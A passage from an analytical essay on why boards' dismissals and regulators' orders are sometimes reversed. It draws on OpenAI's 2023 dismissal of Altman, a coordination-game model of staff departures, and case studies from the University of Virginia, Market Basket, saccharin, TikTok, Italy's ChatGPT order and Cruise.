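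A successor whom the staff trusted might have kept many of them at OpenAI. Murati was the obvious candidate, but the board gave her less than a day to prepare and had not made sure of her support. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner also said that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner thought Murati's backing would have made the decision legitimate, but said Murati was waiting for the wind to pick a direction and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Shear, an outsider whom Murati described to Altman as "rando twitch guy", had even less to offer the staff.

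Murati has given a more favourable account of her role. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), she told a conference in June 2026 that she had acted quickly once she realised the decision might break up the company, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise. This explains why she worked for Altman's return, but it does not answer Toner's complaint that Murati could have used her standing with the staff to prevent the break-up in another way.

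Finally, the directors gave employees little reason to risk their jobs and shares. Their single sentence about candour did not explain what Altman had done. Nadella said he "never got clarity" on it either, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The directors had far more material in Sutskever's memo, but publishing it would have exposed Murati as one of their main sources.

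### How many employees would have left?

The letter is not enough to answer this question, because employees gave up much less by signing than they would have by leaving. Those who signed kept their jobs, and they would not have to leave if the threat worked. Once Altman's return looked possible, refusing to sign may even have seemed riskier than signing. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him.

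The letter was also a tool in the negotiations. Before it went to the board, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it, and she answered that it "wouldn't matter". When Sutskever signed, she told Scott that he had signed "our petition". These exchanges are a reason not to treat the letter as an opinion poll, though they don't show that the employees were insincere.

Actual resignations are better evidence than signatures, because the people who resigned gave up their jobs. Pachocki and several other researchers resigned on the first day, before Microsoft had made its offer. Dozens more employees reportedly announced their departure when Shear took over. These numbers are far below the 745 who signed, but even a partial walkout could have worried the directors. If one signatory in four had left, OpenAI would have lost about 186 people, and those with the rarest skills would have found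 it easiest to go.

Nadella testified that he had feared a mass exit and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. His concern shows that a well-informed outsider found the threat believable, although Microsoft also had an interest in everyone going there.

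### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a general explanation of why the board lost. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by letting it pollute. Each small shareholder knows that their own shares will not decide the outcome, so they may sell even if they would prefer the company to stay clean. Directors who want to keep control may then start polluting before a bidder appears. The natural defence is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI did. The chapter argues from five premises that this defence guarded against the wrong people.

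1. OpenAI's founders shielded its board from shareholders. The directors answered to a charitable purpose, and investors agreed to a cap on their profits.
2. A start-up cannot afford to pay fully in cash for scarce researchers and computing power, and banks are reluctant to lend to it. It therefore pays partly in equity, a share of future profits.
3. Equity changes what employees and suppliers want. People on a fixed salary, like suppliers who are owed a fixed sum, usually prefer a stable company, because they suffer if it fails and gain little if it booms. Those with equity have more reason to favour profitable risks.
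4. Unlike ordinary shareholders, these employees and suppliers can cripple the company by withdrawing something it cannot replace. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders".
5. The rules that protect a board from shareholders do not restrain superstakeholders.

If all five hold, a board that acts against the expected profits must give in or risk the company, even though no investor can vote the board out. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about whether this happened at OpenAI.

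Good evidence supports most of the premises. No shareholder had a vote on the dismissal, yet the dismissal was reversed within days. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity and depended on Microsoft's servers. Nobody tested whether it could have replaced its researchers, but the directors' brief approach to Anthropic suggests that they had no workforce in reserve.

The third premise is much harder to establish, because it concerns motives. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity on the Saturday after the dismissal. This is weak evidence, because few people say under oath that they acted for money, and his stake was worth about 7 billion dollars by the time of the trial. But his stated reason, that he wanted to save the company, is also plausible. Saving OpenAI and saving the value of its shares required the same action, so we cannot tell from what people did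 which mattered more to them. A revolt at a company whose irreplaceable staff had no equity would be more informative. If it had the same outcome, equity would look much less important than the argument assumes.

Equity also works against the argument by making a threat to leave less believable. Employees who hold shares in a company have a reason to want a harmful decision reversed, but they have just as strong a reason not to walk out, since a walkout could make the shares worthless. OpenAI's employees avoided this problem because Microsoft was ready to match what they would lose. The argument therefore also has to assume that somebody outside the company is able and willing to compensate the people who leave. Few organisations could set aside 25 billion dollars for that, though other large technology companies could, including Google and Amazon, which have invested heavily in Anthropic.

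It is also unclear whether the OpenAI dispute was about profit. The directors complained of dishonesty and resistance to oversight, and WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. The problem may therefore be broader than amoral drift. Staff who can undo a dismissal because it threatens the company can do so whatever the board's reason for it, including misconduct unrelated to profit.

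### The case for poor execution

Another possible explanation is that the board could have won but lost because of its own mistakes. Several witnesses thought it had handled the dismissal badly. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said that a director should have contacted Microsoft beforehand. Sutskever, who still defended the reasons for the dismissal in 2026, said that the directors had rushed, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good".

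According to Sutskever's deposition, his memo included a claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had passed this on from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He named several other people in the memo as witnesses or participants but did not interview them. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to speak to them. He had also badly misjudged the staff, whom he had expected not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

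Some facts suggest that better preparation could have changed the outcome. In their letter, the employees complained about how the board handled the dismissal and that it replaced Murati two days later. Murati had at least left open the possibility of serving. Microsoft also did not want to absorb OpenAI. Nadella testified that hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been losing them to competitors. If Murati could have kept the staff together, Microsoft would have had good reason to support her.

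Other facts suggest that preparation would not have been enough. Pachocki and the other researchers who left on the first day had gone before the board made most of its later mistakes. More importantly, Murati and Sutskever, two of the people who knew the case against Altman best, ended up working for his return. A fuller public statement would have told them nothing new, because Sutskever had written the memo, Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and the directors had gone through their reasons with her.

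The two explanations also overlap, because some of the board's mistakes came from its weak position. A thorough investigation would have meant interviewing Altman's colleagues, and early notice to Microsoft would have alerted his most powerful ally. Sutskever wanted secrecy because he thought Altman could stop the process if he found out. A board confident of its support could have investigated openly and taken its time. OpenAI's directors had to choose between preparation and secrecy, and choosing secrecy left them with an untested case and an unprepared successor.

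The superstakeholder argument therefore better explains why a reversal was possible, while poor execution better explains why it came so fast. If Murati had been committed and Microsoft informed, the dismissal might well have held, but only because both had chosen to support it. Murati and Sutskever both said they had acted because they expected the company to fall apart, and neither said they had come to think the complaints against Altman were false.

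## Expectations about others: why some removals hold and others fail

Expectations like Murati's and Sutskever's, that OpenAI would fall apart without Altman, matter in any removal. An employee who thinks a dismissal was justified may still leave if she expects most of her colleagues to go, while one who is furious about it may stay because he expects to be the only one leaving. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, a situation in which each person does best by doing what most of the others do.

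### A model of staying and leaving

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how such a problem works. A board has dismissed the head of an organisation, and each of its 100 employees must decide whether to stay. Staying is worth *s* times the fraction of employees who stay, because a laboratory that has lost half its researchers is a worse place to work. Leaving is worth *w*, whatever the others do. An employee who expects a fraction *p* of the staff to stay will therefore stay herself if

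*sp* > *w*, which is the same as *p* > *w*/*s*.

Suppose that *w* is 0.3*s*. People then stay when they expect more than 30 percent of the staff to stay. If they all expect everybody to stay, staying is worth the full *s*, so they stay. If they all expect an exodus, staying is worth nothing, so they leave. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so the same people with the same opinion of the decision could either accept it or revolt. The board therefore could not predict which would happen by surveying the staff on whether the dismissal was fair.

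Now another employer makes an offer that raises *w* to 0.7*s*. Someone who expects 60 percent of her colleagues to stay would have stayed before the offer but now leaves, although she thinks no worse of the board. Everyone staying is still a possible outcome, but the rest now have no reason to stay if 30 of the 100 employees are certain to leave, whereas before the offer it would have taken at least 70.

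A board can counter this by giving staff more reason to stay, for example by appointing a successor they trust. In the table, *s* starts at 100 and is assumed to rise to 140 with such a successor.

| Situation | Value of staying if all stay (*s*) | Value of leaving (*w*) | Employees stay if they expect more than | Certain leavers needed to empty the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside offer | 100 | 30 | 30% to stay | 70 |
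| Outside offer | 100 | 70 | 70% to stay | 30 |
| Outside offer and trusted successor | 140 | 70 | 50% to stay | 50 |

Real employees differ more than these do. A specialist with several job offers might stay only if she expects 90 percent of the staff to stay, while a colleague with a mortgage and no offers might need to expect only 20 percent to stay. Departures can then spread from those who can leave most easily to those who find it harder, as each group's exit pushes the number remaining below what the next group needs.

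The model also assumes that leaving is safe, as it is for someone with a job waiting. Striking to bring back an old boss is riskier, because management will fire a lone striker but can hardly fire everyone. If striking is worth *v* times the fraction who strike, an employee stays at work when *sp* > *v*(1 − *p*), or *p* > *v*/(*s* + *v*). If *v* equals *s*, she strikes only if she expects at least half of her colleagues to join. Such a strike cannot grow from a handful of people unless something convinces everyone else that thousands are about to follow.

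### How announcements change expectations

A public letter can change what staff expect their colleagues to do. Suppose that 90 percent of the staff sign a threat to resign, and that readers guess half of the signatories mean it. They now expect 45 percent to leave and 55 percent to stay. Without an outside offer, staff prefer to stay if they expect more than 30 percent to stay, so everyone stays and nobody carries out the threat. With the offer, that threshold is 70 percent, so even people who signed without meaning it have a reason to leave. The OpenAI employees named Microsoft as their destination in their letter, so readers learned both that colleagues might leave and that they could afford to leave themselves.

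Unlike hundreds of private complaints, a letter also lets everyone who reads it know that the others have read it too. An employee who has heard only private complaints may be sure that her colleagues are angry but not know whether they know that about each other. The drawback for the signatories is that the board can also read their names.

A respected insider is only one of the 100 employees, so her own choice barely changes the total, but her public statement can change what the others expect. If the whole staff hear her say that she is staying, and each knows how much the others trust her, they might raise their estimate of how many will stay from 60 percent to 80. In the example, that is enough to keep the organisation together despite the outside offer. If she announces that she is leaving, the same trust leads staff to expect fewer people to stay, which weakens the board's position.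 This is why Murati's choice at OpenAI mattered much more than one signature.

Naming a successor can make staying more valuable to staff and also give them a reason to expect others to stay, since someone is staking their reputation on the organisation's future. But the successor has to remain in the job. If they accept and then withdraw, staff learn that a well-informed person considered the position and decided against it.

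### Rulers who divide their opponents

The political scientist Barry Weingast applied this reasoning to governments in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) to explain why officials would respect citizens' rights. A ruler needs support to stay in power, so he will respect two groups' rights if both would turn against him for violating the rights of either. But each group loses something by resisting, and resistance fails unless both join in. Their interests also differ, so without outside help they struggle to agree on when to resist.

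A ruler can exploit those differences by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with the other. Suppose he takes 6 from group A, gives 2 to group B and keeps 4, and a group that resists loses 1 by doing so. If both resist, he has to drop the plan, and A loses 1 instead of 6. If A resists alone, the plan goes ahead and A loses 7. B gains 2 by keeping quiet and loses 1 by helping, so it will help only if it cares about A or fears being robbed next.

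Weingast's remedy is for citizens to agree publicly on limits, for instance in a constitution, so that everyone recognises a violation and expects others to react to it. Respecting the limits is then in the ruler's own interest, and nobody above him has to enforce them. Hadfield and Weingast's *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) extended this work on coordination to legal order in general.

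In a removal, the board is in the position of the ruler in Weingast's model, and the employees are in the position of the citizens. Weingast welcomes citizens' ability to act together because they use it to defend their rights, but employees can use the same ability to save an executive whom the directors were right to dismiss. A board is in a stronger position if some employees gain from the removal, through promotion or a policy change they wanted, because those employees have little reason to join a revolt. Hardly any OpenAI employees stood to gain, since the dismissal threatened the share sale for almost everyone who held shares. A board can also benefit if employees share the view that choosing the chief executive is the board's business, because each can then expect the others to keep working.

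### Testing collective resistance in the laboratory

The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui turned this conflict into a game for paid volunteers. The basic version, described in *Coordinating Collective Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, has one leader and two responders. The leader decides whether to take money at the responders' expense. Each responder then decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to challenge the leader.

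Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, studied cases in which a leader takes money from a victim and shares it with a beneficiary, whose help the victim needs to resist. Joint resistance succeeded 15 percent of the time when participants could communicate only in a restricted way, and 58 percent of the time when they could write whatever they liked.

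The near-fourfold increase is good evidence that people resist together more readily if they can talk freely, even when one of them loses money by resisting. Yet resistance failed in 42 percent of cases, even though only two people had to coordinate. In Cason and Mui's *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), subordinates resisted and leaders transgressed at the same rates whether groups or individuals made the decisions. None of these percentages can be applied to a company, where thousands of people may be involved and their livelihoods are at stake.

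### The University of Virginia, 2012

In June 2012 the University of Virginia's governing board forced out the university's president, Teresa Sullivan, and reinstated her sixteen days later. The head of the board, Helen Dragas, and her deputy, Mark Kington, told Sullivan that most of the members wanted her to leave, and she agreed to resign. The full board had not met to debate or vote on her removal. The public explanation, on 10 June, referred only in general terms to a need for faster change.

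The faculty's elected senate declared that it had no confidence in the board. On 18 June, a large crowd gathered on campus as the board met and chose Carl Zeithaml, the dean of the university's commerce school, as interim president. Kington resigned the next day, and Zeithaml stepped back from the appointment by the end of the week. Virginia's governor, Robert McDonnell, told the board that he would ask all its members to resign unless they settled the matter on 26 June. That day, they voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan.

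Tenured professors are hard to dismiss and risked little by speaking out. They could protest without being confident that many others would join them, so the protest could start small and grow in a way that a strike by insecure workers could not. Its strength did not come from a threat of mass departure, because very few professors could have found posts elsewhere in sixteen days.

The board's members also had a coordination problem. They had given Dragas their support privately, and each could assume that the rest were firm. Then their deputy leader resigned, and the successor they had chosen for Sullivan backed out. McDonnell took no side between Sullivan and the board, but his deadline forced the members to agree on a position they could defend together in public. Even Dragas, who had led the removal, voted to reinstate Sullivan. McDonnell reappointed Dragas to the board soon afterwards,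 but the reversal lasted, and Sullivan remained president until 2018.

### Market Basket, 2014

Two boards of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, removed the same chief executive eleven years apart, and only the second removal held. The fullest account of both is the April 2026 judgment by J. Travis Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over the control of companies.

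Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the chain, and Arthur T. Demoulas had run it since 2008. As Laster (2026) recounts in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, he once told the directors, "There's only one boss in the company." In June 2014 a relative changed sides and gave a majority to the rival branch, led by his cousin Arthur S. Demoulas. The new board fired Arthur T. for failing to provide information and to meet with directors when asked, and replaced him with two co-chief executives.

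The company had more than 25,000 workers and no union, Michigan Public (2025) reported, yet many of them walked out. A few hundred warehouse workers and drivers had an outsized effect by refusing to deliver fresh produce, according to Boston 25 News. Customers who could not find fresh food began to shop elsewhere, whether or not they cared who ran the company. On 20 July management fired eight managers who had led the protests. About 5,000 workers demonstrated the next day, according to OnLabor's *A Backgrounder the Market Basket Strike*. Later rallies drew up to 10,000 people, and a "Save Market Basket" Facebook page spread the message, according to Fortune's *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers* (2014). At each rally, anyone still hesitating could see how many others had already committed themselves.

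Some headquarters staff went six weeks without pay before Arthur T. returned in late August with 17 members of his management team, according to an MIT Sloan case study (2024). By then the company had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and was close to bankruptcy. The rival branch agreed to sell its 50.5 percent share to Arthur T. and his three sisters for $1.6 billion.

The revolt was less spontaneous than it looked. Arthur T. has denied any involvement, but Laster did not believe him. Before the dismissal, Arthur T. had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. If Laster is right, many employees did not have to guess what their colleagues would do, because the managers who normally gave them instructions were organising the walkout.

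### Market Basket, 2025

The sisters later fell out with their brother, Arthur T., who ignored their requests for information and wanted one of his children to succeed him. The sisters together held about 61 percent of the shares, and he held 28 percent. Between 2019 and 2023 they put three independent directors on the five-member board. These directors knew how the previous removal had ended, and in August 2024 they asked Arthur T. not to celebrate the tenth anniversary of the walkout, but a publicity campaign began within days.

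In January 2025 two of them asked a recently retired executive whether the staff would walk out if something happened to Arthur T., and he doubted it. In April they heard from two people that Arthur T.'s lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. They then learned that Arthur T. had paid employees 15 million dollars in bonuses, without the board's approval, to thank them for 2014. They hired a law firm and three public relations firms and formed a committee that excluded his last ally on the board. On 28 May they suspended Arthur T. with pay, along with his lieutenants, two of his children and his brother-in-law. They fired him on 9 September.

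No walkout followed, although many people still wanted him back, so a loss of support does not seem to explain the difference from 2014. After the firing, many shoppers interviewed by the Boston Globe suggested they would join a boycott (Retail Brew, *As a beloved grocery CEO is ousted, consumers fear for Market Basket's*, 2025). Two headquarters workers who supported him told Chesto (*What's happening inside Market Basket?*, 2025) that the office had become confusing and stressful, and one found it more hostile than in 2014.

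One change was in how the company treated likely organisers. In 2014 management fired the protest leaders after the protests had started, which gave the protesters another grievance. In 2025 the board suspended the probable leaders when it suspended their boss, and banned them from company property. Two of them still visited more than 25 company sites to rally support, until the company obtained a court injunction against them.

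Supporters also had no obvious moment to act, because a paid suspension with an investigation and then mediation gives everyone a reason to wait, while a dismissal happens on one day. According to GBH News' *Latest family feud at Market Basket has customers asking what to do* (2025), boycotts had begun immediately in 2014, but eight weeks after the 2025 suspensions the message to customers was still unclear, and even two executives whom the board had fired stopped short of calling for a boycott. By the time an opinion article in the Boston Globe called for one on 1 August, and Arthur T.'s publicists promoted it, shoppers had been going to the stores as usual for two months.

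The board also made it easy to carry on. Familiar executives ran the business during the suspension, and the man who then became interim chief executive had been chief financial officer for 27 years. The company promised that nothing would change for staff or customers. One store worker told the Concord Monitor (2025) that everyone there loved Arthur T., but added, "I don't want to risk my own job." Her managers had told the staff they would work together as a team, as always. In the model's terms, she expected nearly everybody to stay. Just before Christmas, the Salem News (2025) found one of the chain's flagship stores packed, with 22 checkout lines open.

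In 2014 the walkout worked by making the other owners willing to sell to a buyer who could raise the money. This time, even a successful walkout might not have changed the outcome, because Arthur T. would have found it much harder to buy out his opponents. One director valued the company at $4.8 billion or more, which would put the sisters' combined stake at about $2.9 billion. Another thought that no institution was likely to invest even $1.2 billion under the existing governance.

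These changes happened together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. There may not even have been a revolt to prevent. In GBH News' *Without Artie T, Market Basket executives fear a culture shift* (2025), two of the suspended executives said they had never heard Arthur T. mention a work stoppage. The law firm concluded that he had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for one, but the directors had hired that firm, and one director admitted that he had not checked the original rumours. When Laster ruled for the directors on 20 April 2026, he had to decide only whether they had acted in good faith and on a rational basis, which they could have done even if the rumours were false.

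Arthur T. decided not to appeal. His spokesperson complained to Boston 25 News that the courts "overwhelmingly favor decisions made by a board of directors". But by the time of the judgment he had been out of the company for almost eleven months and the stores had never closed, so the court confirmed a removal that was already holding. Days after the judgment, the company promoted a manager who had started there as a bagger in 1976, though it had still not named a permanent chief executive, according to Food Trade News' *Market Basket Announces Management Changes* (2026). In October it was preparing to open another store in Scarborough, Maine, according to WCYY's *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store* (2026).

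The directors knew that the 2014 revolt had succeeded, and they had learned from it whom to suspend. Its success should otherwise have made a second revolt easier, because every employee and customer also knew that the first had worked.

### The removals that attract no attention

Most dismissals don't make national news, and those that do are often the ones that provoke a fight. This makes reversals look more common than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that boards dismiss 1,000 chief executives, 20 of the dismissals provoke an open revolt, and 10 of the revolts succeed. Someone who knows only about the 20 revolts from the newspapers will think boards lose half the time, when they lose 1 percent of the time.

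The rate of reversal among actual dismissals is also biased in the other direction, understating how often supporters prevail because it leaves out the boards they deterred. Suppose another 50 boards wanted to dismiss their chief executives but held back because they correctly expected to lose. If they had all gone ahead, boards would have lost 60 times out of 1,050, or nearly 6 percent.

Figures on chief executives who return to their old jobs can mislead too, unless they separate reversals from later rehiring. Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985 after losing a fight with its board and came back in 1997, but the 1985 decision had stood for more than eleven years before Apple's leaders wanted something different. A useful count would start from all dismissals in some group of companies and record how many the boards reversed within, say, three months, under pressure from people who had something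 to withhold.

Even without such a count, we know enough about the reversals at OpenAI, at the University of Virginia, and at Market Basket in 2014 to rule out some explanations. For instance, supporters don't need equity to reverse a removal, since Virginia's professors held no shares in their university.

The cases cannot show how likely a reversal is or which tactics bring it about. All three revolts had public displays of support, but failed revolts may have had them just as often. A commentator wrote in WGBH's *Market Basket's customers deserve credit too* (2014) that the chain was a very rare case of a consumer boycott working, and that the managers of an ordinary supermarket would have fired the protesters without the public caring. This was only an opinion, but it suggests looking for failed revolts at ordinary companies, where they may have drawn little attention. The second Market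 Basket removal is one of the few quiet outcomes that journalists covered closely, largely because of what had happened the first time.

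## Regulators whose orders are suspended or withdrawn

Unlike the decisions of the directors of OpenAI and Market Basket, a regulator's orders carry the force of law. A company that ignores one risks fines, court orders and the loss of its licence, and employees cannot cancel it by walking out. But a regulator has superiors, whereas OpenAI's directors had nobody above them in the company. A legislature can rewrite a regulator's powers or cut its budget, a president or governor can often decide how strictly to enforce the law, and a court can strike a decision down. Legislators, presidents and governors need votes and campaign money, and the people who use, make or own a regulated product can supply both. Supporters who want to save the product can therefore appeal to these politicians instead of confronting the regulator.

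### Withdrawal, override and non-enforcement

When a public order loses its effect, the regulator's position depends on how that happened. A regulator that withdraws its own order keeps its powers and can issue the order again. The US government withdrew its restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026. In an override, a higher authority, usually a legislature, cancels the order or removes the power to make it, and the regulator cannot act again until the law changes. An order that is not enforced remains valid, so anyone who disobeys it is still breaking the law, and a later government may punish them.

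A legislature that overrides a regulator is using a constitutional power, just as a court does when it hears an appeal. A successful appeal does not count as a reversal, because the court is supposed to decide whether the regulator followed the existing rules, regardless of how many people dislike the result. An override can count as one, since a legislature may change the rules precisely because many people dislike the result. Calling an override a reversal does not imply that the legislature was wrong.

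### Saccharin, 1977

In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to remove saccharin, an artificial sweetener, from food under a 1958 law. The law's "Delaney clause" prohibits any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, and does not let the FDA weigh the additive's benefits against its risks. Three independent experiments had found more bladder cancer in rats that ate large amounts of saccharin, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Cancer Testing Technology and Saccharin* (1977), a report for Congress. Some scientists had suspected that an impurity caused the increase, but a Canadian study found no such increase in a separate group of rats fed the impurity. On 9 March the FDA announced that it had to take saccharin out of the food supply, and it published a proposed ban on 15 April.

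Between 50 and 70 million Americans used saccharin regularly, mostly in diet soft drinks, according to Cummings's *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (1984). (Philip Morris, a tobacco company with its own interest in such controversies, funded this doctoral thesis, though Cummings reported no interference.) Saccharin users had no alternative but sugar, because the FDA had banned the rival sweetener, cyclamate, in 1969. The FDA offered to let companies sell saccharin as a non-prescription drug if they proved it had health benefits, but nobody had ever tested whether it did.

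The diet-food industry tried to mobilise these users. Its trade association, the Calorie Control Council, spent nearly $1 million in less than a month and ran newspaper advertisements urging readers to write to Congress. The FDA had unintentionally given the campaign its best argument. To reassure consumers, the acting commissioner had said that a person would need to drink 800 cans of diet soda a day for life to match the rats' dose, and the industry used the figure to make the experiment look absurd.

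High doses are standard in such tests. A substance that gave cancer to one user in a thousand would cause 50,000 cases among 50 million users, but researchers could not reliably detect so small an effect in a few hundred rats without raising the dose. This reasoning was hard to explain in a newspaper, unlike the joke about 800 cans.

Time reported that two of every three letters and calls from constituents to some congressional offices were soon about saccharin. In the polls Cummings cites, 87 percent of people had felt grateful to the government for banning cyclamate, but only 16 percent felt that way about the proposed saccharin ban.

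Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which became law on 23 November. For 18 months, the Act barred the FDA from restricting saccharin on the basis of any toxicity study already available, but let it act on new evidence. Congress also commissioned further research and required a label warning that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Glass reported in *Health Officials Respond To Vote on Saccharin Ban* (1977) that, after the House vote, J. Winston, the acting director of a health-policy information office, attributed the delay largely to pressure from constituents. Winston thought the FDA was probably right but did not oppose the delay, because he believed emotion had made rational debate impossible.

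Congress then renewed the moratorium repeatedly, and the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. By then, scientists had begun to doubt that the rat results applied to people, and eventually established that saccharin causes the tumours by a mechanism not relevant to humans. The government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, and a law repealed the warning label that December, according to the fact sheet *Artificial Sweeteners and Cancer*.

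The FDA announced a ban on saccharin and published a proposal, but Congress stepped in before the agency completed the ban. Still, the Delaney clause already ordered the removal of any additive that causes cancer, and the FDA had found that saccharin caused cancer in animals. Congress suspended that order for one popular product, so this was an override, though an unusually early one.

### TikTok, 2025–2026

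In April 2024 Congress passed a law to make ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, sell the video app's US operations. Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the app to spy on or influence Americans. If ByteDance did not sell, the law would prohibit other companies from distributing or hosting the app in the United States starting 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the prohibition took effect.

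No administration has enforced the law against TikTok. President Joe Biden, who had one day left in office when it took effect, had decided not to enforce it, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Law* (2025). On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump signed *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025). This order instructed the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, so that the government could find a solution "while saving a platform used by 170 million Americans". It also ruled out later penalties for anything companies did during the pause, and instructed the attorney general to resist any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the law.

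The attorney general also had to write to the companies that distributed or hosted TikTok, assuring them that they had broken no law and faced no liability. They needed the assurance because the law allows fines of up to $5,000 for each user a company helps reach the app. For 170 million users, the theoretical maximum is $850 billion. Even a 1 percent chance of paying that in full would mean an expected loss of $8.5 billion, far more than hosting one app could be worth.

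TikTok went offline the night before the law took effect and returned within a day, after Trump had promised to suspend enforcement. Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, did not restore the app until 13 February, after the attorney general, Pam Bondi, had written to them. The law therefore continued to restrict TikTok for more than three weeks after the president had said he would not enforce it.

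Trump postponed enforcement four more times. His order of 25 September 2025, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, lists the previous deadlines as 5 April, 19 June, 17 September and 16 December, and allows another 120 days. OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026) noted that the law permitted only one extension and that the Justice Department took no public action to investigate violations.

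The standoff ended with a sale on 22 January 2026, a day before the last postponement ran out. TikTok transferred its US business to a joint venture in which the technology company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX together own 45 percent, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the law would have treated the venture as foreign-controlled. TikTok had 200 million American users by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026).

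Whether the sale satisfies the law is disputed. The law also prohibits the new company from cooperating with ByteDance on the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. In March 2026 two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors Alphabet and Meta sued in a federal appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* reported that they want the court to declare the extensions unlawful and that they argue the sale does not comply with the law. In May the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the investors had filed too late and lacked standing, meaning an injury of their own that entitles them to sue (MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal*, 2026).

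A valid order can go unenforced for years if nobody who objects has standing to challenge the decision not to enforce it. TikTok, its users and the app stores all gained from the postponements, so none of them had a reason to sue. The people the law was meant to protect each lost a little security, but a court may consider that injury too vague to give them standing.

The postponements reversed the law by leaving it unenforced, but it eventually had some effect. ByteDance gave up majority ownership of the US business, which it had gone to the Supreme Court to keep. Government lawyers later concluded, in July 2026, that a separate ban on using TikTok on government devices no longer applied, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

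### Two orders that held

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training its models on that data, told people too little about what it collected, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the order disproportionate. But EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent, so the government could not tell the Garante to withdraw it. In April the Garante published a list of conditions, most of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. They included explaining how it used personal data, letting people object to that use and asking users to confirm their age. The service returned on 28 April. The Garante had lifted its order, but this was not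 a reversal, because OpenAI had first done most of what it asked.

Users could evade the order more easily than OpenAI could. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italian programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found that their output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More people in Italy also began using tools to bypass internet blocks. The people who missed ChatGPT most could often keep using it, which may have reduced the pressure on the Garante.

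Seven months later, California stopped the driverless taxis that Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran in San Francisco. Riders could not get around the order by disguising their internet address. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

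On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's permits to operate cars without a human driver. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had at first shown them a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, but Cruise denied this.

The department told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement, but the company never ran a driverless taxi service in California again. It halted its driverless cars nationwide within days of the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, when the suspension had lasted almost fourteen months.

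### Why some orders were easier to undo

The four cases differ in several ways at once:

| Order | Who wanted the product kept | What officials had to do | How the product could return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin ban, US | 50–70 million users and an organised industry | Complete a new rule | Proof of health benefits, for sale as a drug only | Congress blocked the ban |
| TikTok law, US | 170 million users, creators and investors | Penalise app stores and hosting companies | Sale of the US business | A year without enforcement, then a disputed sale |
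| ChatGPT order, Italy | OpenAI and its users in Italy | Threaten a fine | A short list of conditions | Held for four weeks, until OpenAI made changes |
| Cruise suspension, California | General Motors and local riders | Suspend existing permits | An application for reinstatement | Held until the business closed |

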